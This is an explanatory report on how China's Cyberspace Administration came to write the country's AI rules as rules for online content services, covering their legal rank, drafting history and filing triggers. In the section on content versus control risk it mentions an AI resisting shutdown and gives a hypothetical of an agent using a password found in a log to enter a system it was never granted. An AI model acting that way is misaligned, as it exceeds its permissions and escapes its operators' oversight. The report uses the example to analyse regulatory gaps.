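# Why China's AI regulation is organized around content services and the Cyberspace Administration

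## China's internet regulators, the ranks of its rules, and the difference between content risk and control risk

China's binding rules on artificial intelligence grew out of its rules for websites, news apps and social media. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content, drafted most of them. The rules cover AI mainly as an internet information service, the legal category for providing information to users over the internet. A company generally has to file a chatbot with the CAC to offer it to the Chinese public. The agency's director, Zhuang Rongwen, wrote in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), an essay on governing the online environment for the party journal *Qiushi*, that more than 1,300 generative AI services had completed this filing by December 2026.

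### One office with two names

The CAC is one organisation with two names. Its state name in Chinese translates literally as State Internet Information Office. Its party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and under that name it staffs a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a State Council notice of March 2018 placed the CAC among the institutions directly under the party's Central Committee, outside the system of the State Council, China's cabinet. The wording of statutes fits that reading, since they refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", where one would expect "other State Council departments" if the CAC were one of them.

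Officials still use both names. On 20 September 2026 the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun deputy director of the CAC in the same announcement as several vice ministers, as Xinhua reported in *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). Two months earlier the office had used its party name when it opened a four-month campaign to protect minors online, according to China Daily's *Nationwide campaign launched to bolster online protection of minors* (2026). The CAC's website lists Zhuang's three titles in this order: deputy head of the party's propaganda department, director of the party office, and director of the state agency.

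The party half gives the CAC a reach that an ordinary regulator lacks. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the commission brings together the heads of all the important party and state bodies. When the CAC needs a ministry's cooperation, it therefore asks as the secretariat of a commission on which the minister probably sits.

It also makes the agency opaque. DigiChina found in 2022 that the CAC published no organisation chart, budget or annual report on information disclosure, all of which Chinese agencies normally release. It was also unclear whether anyone could sue the CAC. A court ruled in 2019 that its Harbin branch was not an administrative organ open to lawsuits, but the Shanghai branch defended a case in 2020, apparently without raising that objection. DigiChina later noted that the CAC did publish a draft revision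 of its enforcement procedures in September 2022, but the existing procedures dealt with online content. Anyone studying how the agency handles AI depends heavily on what it chooses to release.

The CAC works in three fields, and its powers are stronger in some than in others. Its first field was content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 added the coordination of cybersecurity, and two laws of 2021 added data security and personal information. *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), released for comment in July 2026, is a draft revision of the general measures on internet information services that shows how agencies divide the work. The CAC first drafted the revision with the industry and police ministries. Under Article 4, the CAC coordinates cybersecurity work across the country, but it supervises online content and enforces the rules on it directly. The telecom regulator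 handles market entry and network resources. The police protect networks and pursue cybercrime, and the state security organs deal with online threats to national security. Under this division, an AI system that breaks into a server is closer to the police's work than to the CAC's core work.

Provinces copy the central arrangement. In Henan, the provincial party secretary chairs the cyberspace commission and the governor is deputy chair. Liu and Zhang's *省委网络安全和信息化委员会会议召开* (2026) reports that at the commission's meeting on 15 September 2026, the secretary focused on guiding online opinion, ideological struggle, clean-up campaigns and network defence, with only one clause on AI. Local offices answer to both the provincial party committee and the central office. The Qinghai Cyberspace Administration's *青海省委网信办召开室务会（扩大）会议 专题学习党的二十届五中全会精神* (2026), a notice about studying a party plenum, records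 officials telling staff to follow instructions from both. Companies that want to launch a generative model deal with offices like these.

### Why the rank of a rule matters

Most of China's AI rules are what Chinese law calls departmental rules, which rank below both laws and State Council regulations, though English-language writers tend to call them all "regulations". A document's title doesn't reliably show its rank. The general measures on internet information services are a State Council regulation, while the measures on generative AI are a departmental rule.

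| Rank | Who issues it | Penalties it can create | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any, including detention | Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Any except loss of liberty | Network data security regulations |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Warnings, notices of criticism and capped fines, where no higher text covers the conduct | The CAC's three main AI rules |
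| Standard | Technical committees such as TC260 | None of its own | Safety requirements for generative AI |
| Guidance document | Party or state bodies | None | 2021 guiding opinions on algorithms |

Rank limits departmental rules in two ways, the first of which concerns duties. Under Article 91 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a departmental rule must implement a higher-ranking measure, either a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without such a basis, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies or enlarge its own powers.

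Ministries are also limited in the penalties they can set. Where a law or State Council regulation already sets penalties, a ministry can only fill in details within that range, under Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). Where no such law or regulation exists, the ministry can introduce warnings, notices of criticism or fines, and the State Council caps the fines. Its notice on applying the penalty law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), sets the cap at only 100,000 yuan, well under US$20,000. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan for violations that involve life and health or financial safety and have done harm. Any higher limit needs the State Council's approval.

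In 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion. It could do so because it relied on the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws; a departmental rule alone would have allowed only a far smaller fine. The CAC likewise has a strong law to use against a chatbot provider that mishandles personal data. But if an AI system does something harmful that no law or State Council regulation covers, a new CAC rule could set only a small fine for it, and the CAC might lack the legal basis to impose a new duty at all.

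In 2022, DigiChina questioned whether the CAC, as a party body, could issue departmental rules. It judged that the agency clearly had the power to make rules on its own only for online content and cross-border data transfers. The 2023 revision of the Legislation Law eased the problem by adding "bodies prescribed by law" to the list of rule-makers. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a party entity with a nominal state identity that had gained its rule-making power from a statute. The CAC looks like a similar case. But it began writing AI rules in 2021, before the revision, when its legal authority was firmest for content. That is one plausible reason why the rules are organized around content services, though confirming that officials reasoned this way would require evidence from the drafting history.

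Standards and guidance documents carry no penalties of their own, but a standard becomes enforceable when a binding text or a regulator requires compliance with it. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under CAC guidance and writes the technical tests that rules leave unspecified. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such documents as equivalent to law, since voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute and still be ignored without penalty. In China, guidance is sometimes an early version of a later binding rule. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) traces algorithm filing, the duty to submit details of an algorithm to the CAC, to guiding opinions of September 2021. The rule that made filing compulsory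 came out that December.

### Three AI rules and their co-signers

When a subject falls within the powers of two or more departments, Article 92 of the Legislation Law requires either the State Council to make a regulation or the departments to make a rule jointly. AI nearly always falls within several departments' powers, so departments issue most of the important rules jointly.

The recommendation-algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, govern the systems that determine what people see in feeds and rankings, and they created the CAC's algorithm registry. The CAC issued them with the market regulator and two ministries, one for industry and information technology and the other for public security, which runs the police. The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023, issued by the CAC and the same two ministries without the market regulator. They cover text, images, audio and video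 that software generates or alters, and require labels on material that could mislead the public. The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023 and cover chatbots and similar services, including the data that developers train them on.

According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), the CAC writes the draft of a rule, often with help from scholars whose think tanks belong to other ministries, and brings in the co-signers when the text becomes final. Their signatures secure bureaucratic support, add enforcement capacity, and show which agencies have a recognised stake. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which is responsible for research, signed neither of the first two rules.

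This practice continued in April 2026, when the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, in force from 15 July, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin from the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security Technology. The same issue carries trial measures on AI ethics review from ten bodies, led by the industry ministry. So the CAC usually writes the rules on AI, but other agencies can also take the lead.

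### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. To English readers, "AI safety" suggests a system that behaves as its makers intend, while "security" suggests hackers or the state protecting itself. A translator has to pick one, which can imply something the Chinese doesn't. Sheehan points out that the report companies write for the algorithm registry, usually translated as a "security self-assessment", could also be translated as a "safety self-assessment". A reader who saw only the second translation might suppose that Chinese firms have been testing for runaway AI since 2022.

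The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The Henan meeting called for guarding against the *anquan* risks of AI applications, in the middle of a passage on network defence and data protection. The context suggests security in the narrow sense, but the word itself is ambiguous. The only reliable way to tell is to check what a document requires people to test, report or stop.

### Content risk and control risk

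Content risk is the risk of harm from what a system shows or tells people. Control risk is the risk of harm from a system acting against or beyond its operators' intentions, such as by taking access nobody gave it or resisting shutdown.

When a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to a political question, the regulator sees the harm in the answer itself. A tester can find it by asking the question, and the provider can block it with a filter. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other software. An agent asked to fix a slow database might find an administrator's password in a log file and use it to enter a second system that nobody had given it access to. Everything it tells its user may be polite, accurate and lawful, so a filter on its answers would not catch the intrusion. Somebody would have to check what permissions the agent held, what it did with them, and whether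 a person could have stopped it in time.

That last point is the difficult one. Prabhakar and colleagues note that an agent can complete several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews the result, and that existing policy often does not directly address authority, monitoring and intervention. The agent could also be running inside the company that built it rather than as a public service.

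Content risk and control risk can overlap, as when an agent floods a forum with invented news that nobody asked for. Deliberate misuse is a separate matter, because an agent that breaks into a bank on a criminal's instructions has done what its operator wanted.

Chinese officials do not draw the line in quite this way. Zhuang writes that governance now covers data, algorithms, large models and agents as well as information, and that it manages conduct and actors as well as content. The essay lists technology getting "out of control" (失控) among the growing risks, but none of the examples that follow involves a system acting against its own operator. They are deepfakes, false information, poisoned data, addictive or biased algorithms, and agents that criminals exploit.

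### Two questions and the evidence for them

Policy histories are the most direct evidence of why the Cyberspace Administration came to write China's AI rules, and why it wrote them as rules for online services. They record who raised an issue, who drafted the text and what had alarmed them. Legal texts also help, since they show which older powers and definitions the drafters reused.

The implications for control risk are harder to work out, and the evidence is more scattered. Many of the duties begin only when a service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capability", so the wording of the rules matters for any agent that works out of public view. Test standards set out what a provider has to measure. Registry and enforcement records show what the CAC does in practice, though Pi and colleagues found that the public part of the registry holds only basic facts, such as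 an algorithm's developer and stated purpose. Chinese bodies discuss loss of control most openly in official frameworks, but these carry no penalties. Incidents and laboratory tests provide concrete cases for testing the rules. If the CAC's system turns out to fit control risk badly, the records of the industry, police and science ministries could help identify an agency to take it on.

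## What policy histories show about how the CAC came to write the AI rules

The legal category that now covers chatbots, internet information services, is older than the CAC, which enforces it. On 25 September 2000 the State Council issued its measures on these services, *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000). Article 2 defines them broadly enough to include both the news sites of the time and today's chatbots. Paid services needed a licence, while free ones had to file with the telecom authorities. Article 15 banned content including subversion, rumours and pornography, and providers had to guarantee that what they offered was lawful.

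Responsibility for that content was divided among several departments. Under Article 18, the ministry for the information industry and the provincial telecom offices were responsible for supervising the services. Other departments, including those for news, publishing, education, health, commerce, police and state security, were each responsible for supervising content in their own field.

### How the CAC gained authority over online content

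On 4 May 2011 the State Council's General Office announced a State Internet Information Office, as Xinhua's *China sets up State Internet information office* (2011) reported the same day. According to the announcement, quoted in Farahmand's *China Launches Agency to Oversee Internet Control* (2011), the office would coordinate and supervise online content management and approve businesses that reported news online. Farahmand wrote that it would probably consolidate work that the industry ministry, the police ministry and others were doing separately.

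The CAC began as a fairly junior body. China Media Project's *More signals on social media control in China* (2011) places it under the State Council Information Office, the government's publicity arm. By that December, its director was setting out the official position on social media in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, during a campaign against microblog rumours.

The CAC's most important grant of power is a single sentence in the State Council's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), dated 26 August, which authorised the "re-established" office to manage online content nationwide and enforce the rules on it. The office kept the Chinese name it had used since 2011, so some histories date the CAC to that year and others to 2014. Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) linked the notice to false reports and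 libel on social media, and neither text mentions AI.

In March 2018 the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) turned the party's leading group on cybersecurity into the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which the CAC serves under its party name. The same item upgraded the leading groups on reform, the economy and foreign affairs, so the change was more about strengthening the party centre than about the internet. It raised the CAC's standing but gave it no new power to make rules.

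The State Council has never updated the measures of 2000 to reflect this history. It amended them in December 2024, and *新法规目录* (2025), a list of new rules from Han Kun Law Offices, gives 20 January 2025 as the effective date. But the official schedule of changes, *国务院决定修改的行政法规* (2024), altered only Article 5, on prior approval for fields such as news and education. Article 18 therefore kept its old list of supervisors, which does not include the CAC. The draft revision of July 2026 would add the agency.

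### Working backwards from finished clauses

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) is the fullest history of the AI rules themselves. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from a finished regulation, splits it into its terms and duties, and looks for where each one first appeared. For example, he searched state media for the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" to find when party newspapers began complaining about the practice. He also talked to advisers who took part in the drafting.

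In his 2023 study, Sheehan describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. Something changes in the world, such as the arrival of a new app. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities then determine whether it counts as a problem. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about what to do, and finally the bureaucracy writes a rule. Issues often move back and forth between the layers. Xi seems to have set the general direction and left the details alone. Sheehan notes that state media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields but did not do so for these rules.

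The method has weaknesses. A search that starts from surviving clauses will miss the proposals that officials dropped. The 2024 study also covers only rules that the CAC drafted, so it can't show on its own why another agency didn't draft them. The wider list of documents in the 2023 study is more useful for that. A funnel in which issues can move in any direction will fit almost any sequence of events, which limits its value for prediction. In 2023 Sheehan thought a draft of a national AI law could appear that year or the next, followed by up to eighteen months of revision. In February 2026 Xuechen Chen of Northeastern University London told Northeastern Global News (2026) that China still had no such law.

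### A news feed without an editor

The first AI rule began with an argument over Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. Its algorithm chose stories to match each reader's interests. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao should not try to teach its users values and had no need of an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year, Xi had demanded that official media serve the party. The *People's Daily* replied on 23 December, without naming Toutiao, that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

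The criticism peaked in September 2017. On three consecutive days, the newspaper's website published articles attacking recommendation algorithms, first for spreading vulgar content, then for trapping readers in "information cocoons", and then for harming the creators whose work they carried. The last article called on the government to improve its regulations.

Officials acted against ByteDance before they had a rule for recommendation algorithms. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned managers of ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, over vulgar content and the lack of a news permit. Two days later the app replaced its social-news channel with one named after Xi's "new era" slogan. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator separately imposed a permanent ban on another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. ByteDance's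 founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly.

Sheehan accepts that some of the complaints were fair, since Toutiao had run dubious medical advertisements and had a persistent problem with near-pornographic material. In his account, though, the main issue was who decided what people read. When a newspaper or website featured a story, the party could hold a person responsible for the choice. Toutiao left the choice to software that followed readers' tastes. The later rules support this reading, because they require platforms to have people intervene in lists of trending topics.

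The algorithm was doing what ByteDance had built it to do, but the party wanted a different result, so this was not a case of control risk.

### Face swaps and the first attempts at rules

Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, became a public issue in China in February 2019, when someone using the name "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the lead actress's face with another star's. The clip went viral, and he took it down and apologised within two days. By April a legislative subcommittee had announced an amendment to the draft civil code against faking a person's likeness with information technology, explaining that "some ministries" had raised the problem.

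Sheehan traces the first two AI rules to official worries about online content, but his evidence on deepfakes is more mixed. The first legal response protected people against misuse of their faces, and the early public debate in China was about copyright, actors' incomes and ethics as well as false information.

The CAC then began studying the subject. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies, universities and state bodies, to form a technical committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, led the work. In its first year the committee studied recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and tools for detecting illegal content. It drafted a pledge for companies to sign and collected examples of deepfake software from companies. It also drafted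 technical requirements for news recommendation, which became a certification scheme by 2020. It is unclear how much of this work reached the later rules, but it gave the CAC a chance to try out ideas before it had to write law.

Another scare, over the face-swapping app Zao, sped up the rulemaking. Zao came out in August 2019 and topped Apple's Chinese download chart within days. In November the CAC, with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, issued rules on online audio and video that banned fake news made with deep learning and required labels on false audiovisual material. Rules on the "online information content ecosystem" followed in December. They sorted content into encouraged, discouraged and illegal categories and directed platforms to adjust their recommendations accordingly.

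The CAC had treated both technologies as content problems two years before the first dedicated AI rule. The 2019 texts were vague about which products they covered and what a user's "right to choose" meant in practice, and the CAC tends to fix weak rules by issuing new ones.

### From a party outline to published drafts

Covid-19 slowed this work in early 2020. That December, the party's Central Committee issued an outline for building a "rule-of-law-based society" by 2025. Most of it was a long list of legal tasks, but its section on the internet called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. According to Sheehan's 2023 study, it was the first central party document to call for either.

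Sheehan reads the outline as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the regulator for both subjects and had got them onto the party's list. The outline alone looks like an order from above that the CAC carried out, but the dates fit Sheehan's reading, as the summonses, the technical committee and the 2019 rules all came before it. This is still an inference from the order of events, and confirming it would require a record of who proposed the two items.

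The CAC published its draft rule on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021. On 17 September, it and eight other bodies issued the Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms, which set the general direction for regulating online algorithms through 2024. The other signatories were the party's propaganda department, the ministries for education, science, industry, public security and culture, and the market and broadcasting regulators. Pi and colleagues trace algorithm filing to this document, but the CAC had already published its draft. The opinions look more like a way to win the rest of the government's support for the rule than its source.

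The final version followed on 31 December 2021. The deep synthesis rules came out in draft in January 2022 and in final form that November. The CAC issued both drafts in its name alone, and its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law seems to have written them. A draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to the ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries. The agency may consult more than a hundred outside experts on one rule, and some of them write parts of the text. It relies on them because it knows a lot about controlling content but much less about the technology.

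### Couriers, prices and an open draft

The recommendation rules also contain duties unrelated to news. The clearest example is a clause requiring platforms to protect workers whose orders, pay and hours depend on an algorithm. Sheehan traces this clause to a magazine article.

By 2020 about six million people delivered food for Chinese apps, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98 percent of the market. Their software set delivery times so tight that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of this, drawing on years of research by Chinese labour sociologists. The article provoked an outcry online. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, but many commentators thought this just moved the burden onto customers.

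In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve their dispatch algorithms. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told delivery companies to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set deadlines. The CAC's August draft included protection for workers. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article was the reason, so this link is better supported than most of the others he draws.

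The rules on price discrimination came after customers grew angry at platforms that used their data to charge loyal users more, a practice known in Chinese as "killing the familiar". The government was also cracking down on large technology companies at the time. A related ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition first appeared in the final version of the rules, when the market regulator, which enforces competition law, became a co-signer. Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for this ban.

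These concerns could share one rule because the CAC had chosen to regulate a type of software. News feeds, shopping apps and courier schedules all rely on algorithms that rank or assign things, so the same draft rule could cover complaints about any of them. The agency was also unusually likely to hear the complaints, because it monitors and censors online discussion. Couriers who organised got a much harsher response, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

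The origins of the algorithm registry are harder to trace, and Sheehan can't tell which of several possible influences mattered most. Chinese agencies have long kept registers of things as varied as building projects and the colour of people's cars. The industry ministry's predecessor ran the first website registers, and the CAC started one for blockchain services in 2019. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for an algorithm register in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, another expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies used.

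### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

The party's 2020 outline used the Chinese word for deepfakes, which contains the word for forgery. The draft rules of January 2022 used "deep synthesis" instead. The term came from Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. Tencent also owns games, video platforms and a film studio, and it had plans for AI-generated media in all three.

In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report on the commercial future of AI-generated content. The institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific name that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed calling the whole field "deep synthesis", a term Chinese state media had never used. It acknowledged that fraud and disinformation were real dangers but advised governments not to rush into regulation. Over the next year and a half, some people in policy circles began using the new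 term. The CAC then adopted it in its draft rules, and used "deepfake" only in an article explaining them.

How the term got from the report into the draft is unknown. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or that officials may have picked up a word experts were already using.

Tencent may have won the argument over the name, but the report may also have led to broader rules than the company wanted. Regulators had been worried mainly about swapped faces. The report showed them how many other things belonged to the same field, and the final rules also covered generated text, voices and images. Sheehan allows that officials might have written broad rules anyway. The CAC had rules for machine-written text five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots already fell under a rule on internet information services when officials turned to them.

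### Why the Science Ministry did not write the binding rules

In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology seemed a more natural choice than the CAC to make AI policy. According to Sheehan's 2023 study, the ministry played a large part in the State Council's July 2017 AI development plan, which included a timetable for developing regulations up to 2030. In June 2019 an expert committee linked to the ministry published eight principles for AI governance, including that AI should be safe and controllable.

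The same ministry committee also issued ethical norms in September 2021, eight days after the Guiding Opinions. They called for humans to keep control of AI systems and bear ultimate responsibility for them. The ministry also drafted a text on ethics in science and technology, which the Central Committee and the State Council issued in March 2022. These were more senior bodies than those that issued any of the CAC's rules. But the ministry's documents were principles and guidance for researchers and developers, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them.

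Sheehan's explanation is that the ministry deals with research and development and was poorly placed to regulate online content or commercial apps. The 2000 measures fit this explanation. Article 18 names the departments for telecoms, commerce and policing but not the science authorities, though its list is open-ended. The agencies that now do those three jobs are the ones that co-signed the recommendation rules with the CAC.

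The 2023 generative AI measures are a useful check on this. They cover how companies train models as well as what the models produce, and both the Science Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed them. Neither had signed the earlier binding rules on feeds and fake videos.

This division of labour matters for control risk because it left the idea that people must be able to control an AI system mainly in the Science Ministry's documents in these years, while the CAC was writing the binding rules about content.

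### Four explanations for the CAC's lead

Four explanations for the CAC's role are in circulation, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Who should draft the rules | What the rules should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The party puts information control first | A body the party trusts with content | Duties about public opinion, with other uses of AI left for later |
| The CAC already had the legal power | The CAC, with co-signers where a rule goes beyond content | Old definitions and tools applied to new technology |
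| Agencies compete for territory | Whichever agency moves first | Clauses that other agencies want in return for signing |
| Firms and the public apply pressure | No clear prediction | Clauses of little direct use to the party, and softer final texts |

The aim of controlling information explains why China began with recommendation feeds. A government worried about AI in general would hardly have started there, and the term "artificial intelligence" never appears in the rule on feeds. That aim explains less well why the CAC wrote the rules, because the propaganda department and the broadcasting regulator also police content for the party. The broadcasting regulator punished ByteDance in the same month as the CAC did.

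There is also some evidence that agencies competed. The two regulators acted separately against ByteDance in 2018, the CAC expanded into keeping registers, and the market regulator seems to have got its own clause. But Sheehan's history mentions no rival draft of a rule on recommendation algorithms, and the think tank that advised the CAC belonged to the industry ministry. Rivalry probably affected particular clauses more than it determined which agency wrote the rules, although a private struggle might have left few traces.

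Chen and Xu make the best case that pressure from society shaped the rules, in *State, society, and market* (2025). They object to accounts that explain everything China does as an effort to keep the regime in power, and argue that the state, companies and the public produce the rules together. They collected laws, standards, guidelines and company policies on the protection of minors and the regulation of content, and sorted them by who was involved, which norms were at stake and which policy tools were used.

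Some of their findings are hard to explain as censorship. Limits on children's screen time began with online games in 2005 and later spread to video apps and generative AI, with strong support from parents. The draft generative AI measures required providers to prevent addiction among all users, but the final version covered only minors. In 2024 a popular video blogger invented a story about finding a Chinese child's lost homework in Paris. The police penalised the blogger for spreading rumours, and the major platforms then went further and imposed a permanent ban, ending an income of at least 20 million yuan a year. Chen and Xu point out that advertisers don't want to be associated with fakes, so the platforms had commercial reasons to be strict.

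The study's choice of cases is a problem because it makes cooperation easy to find. The study covers these two areas partly because public and private actors visibly interact in them, and it leaves politically sensitive fields for separate study. Documents are also better evidence of who took part than of whose wishes counted. Above all, the study's evidence concerns what the rules contain and has little bearing on who wrote them. Its own tables list the CAC as an issuer of most of the AI rules, and Northeastern Global News' article on the study describes the CAC as the lead regulator.

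Public pressure also draws regulators' attention to some problems more than others. The face-swap clip, Zao and the *Renwu* article all caused an uproar online, where the CAC was already watching. None of them involved a system acting against its operator. An AI agent that exceeded its permissions inside a company's own network might cause serious damage without anyone posting about it, and regulators responding to public pressure would be slow to notice.

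The CAC's existing powers best explain why it wrote the AI rules. Its 2014 mandate covered all online content, whatever the industry or technology. The Guiding Opinions and the first two AI rules all have "internet information services" or a close variant in their titles, which put the new subjects inside that mandate. Chen and Xu's evidence on reused tools, such as the age limits first built for games, fits this explanation at least as well as their own. Legal power doesn't explain the timing, however. The CAC had held its mandate for five years before it wrote anything on deepfakes or recommendation feeds, and it acted only in response to Toutiao and the face-swap scare. The mandate was also a choice by the State Council, which created it in one sentence and could have given it to another agency.

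By 2023 the CAC also had the advantage of experience. ChatGPT was a leap in technology, and there was no Chinese scandal behind it comparable to Toutiao's. Yet the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI in April, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and was again the only agency named on it. A different part of the CAC, the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, seems to have written this draft. The bureau could build on the CAC's working registry and two earlier rules, which no other ministry had.

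## What the legal texts cover and where their duties begin

The CAC's three AI rules all regulate services, and they require filing and security assessments for services that could sway public opinion. A developer can therefore have many duties for one use of a model and very few for another.

The recommendation rules apply to anyone who uses certain algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China. Article 2, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), lists these algorithms as ones that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter searches or make dispatch decisions. The rules therefore covered generative algorithms nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

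The deep synthesis rules cover more of the supply chain. They bind both the companies that run a service and "technical supporters", who supply technology to a service that someone else runs. Article 13, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an archived English translation, also requires app stores to check whether a service has completed its assessment and filing. The generative AI measures also cover companies that supply models to others, but do so through their definition of a provider. Article 22, in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, defines a provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer a service, including through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

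| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers filing and assessment | Main duties | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Providers of internet information services that use the listed algorithms | Public opinion properties or social mobilisation capability | Review algorithms regularly, stop illegal content, let users switch off personalisation; if triggered, file within 10 working days of starting the service and assess its security | CAC; industry and police ministries; market regulator |
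| Deep synthesis, January 2023 | Providers, technical supporters, users and app stores | The same test; tools that edit faces or voices, or make sensitive scenes, need an assessment in any case | Verify users' identities, check inputs and outputs, label generated content, secure training data | CAC; industry and police ministries |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | Anyone offering content-generating services to the mainland public | The same test | Use lawful training data, label content, stop and report illegal output, explain data and algorithms to inspectors | CAC; planning agency; education, science, industry and police ministries; broadcasting regulator |

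Most routine duties apply to every provider within a rule's scope. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilize the public must also file their algorithms and complete a security self-assessment, both of which give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a record of the company.

The penalties are light. Under Article 31 of the recommendation rules, a company that fails to file risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The upper figure is the most the State Council normally lets a departmental rule impose. The generative AI measures set no fine. Where no law covers the conduct, officials can warn or criticise the provider, order it to fix the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension would cost the provider of a popular chatbot far more than 100,000 yuan, but a company that uses a model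 only in its own offices has no public service to suspend.

### From forums and blogs to chatbots

The trigger's wording comes from the regulation of online news. In October 2017 the CAC published rules on new technology in news services, which DigiChina translated as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). The rules based the strictness of an assessment on a technology's influence on news and opinion and its capacity for social mobilisation.

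A year later the CAC extended the idea to other online services. According to Sabio's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*, it issued the rules jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, and they took effect on 30 November 2018. Article 2, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), covers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can incite people to do something specific. China Media Project summarized the targets as services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action.

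A provider must assess itself before it launches such a service or adds technology that greatly changes the service's influence on opinion. It must also do so within 30 working days if growth in its user numbers greatly changes that influence, or if the spread of harmful information shows that its safeguards are weak. City-level officials can order an assessment in other circumstances by writing to the provider. This lets them respond to dangers nobody foresaw in 2018, but only where the company provides an internet information service.

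Article 5 lists what the provider must examine, including its moderation staff, checks on users' real identities, logs of what users did and posted, the names of accounts and groups, complaint channels, and arrangements for helping the police. The list also includes the risk of "losing control", which refers to social mobilisation, or crowds, though an English reader might take it for an early reference to runaway AI.

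All three AI rules require filing and security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The recommendation rules set out these duties in Articles 24 and 27, the deep synthesis rules in Articles 19 and 20, and the generative AI measures in Article 17. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures named the 2018 provisions, but the final version refers only to "relevant national regulations". None of the three rules defines the phrase, so the list of forums and blogs in the 2018 provisions remains the closest thing to a definition.

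A chatbot that talks to one person at a time fits that list poorly. It could still meet the second part of the definition, since a persuasive chatbot might incite many people separately. The CAC generally expects public chatbots to file, so it evidently reads the phrase broadly. The phrase would be much harder to apply to an agent that reconfigures a company's servers, because the agent has no audience.

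Article 23 of the recommendation rules requires the CAC and its partner agencies to grade services by their influence on public opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of the data they handle and degree of interference in users' activities. Officials could use the last two criteria to put some AI agents in a stricter class. But the article has no criterion for what a system can do without a person's approval.

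### What changed between the April draft and the final measures

The generative AI measures became much milder in the three months between the draft and the final text. By the final text, six other regulators had joined the CAC, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The table uses the English translation of the draft in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

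| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China, with a written exemption for other uses |
| Assessment and filing | Before any service to the public | Only for services that meet the public-opinion trigger |
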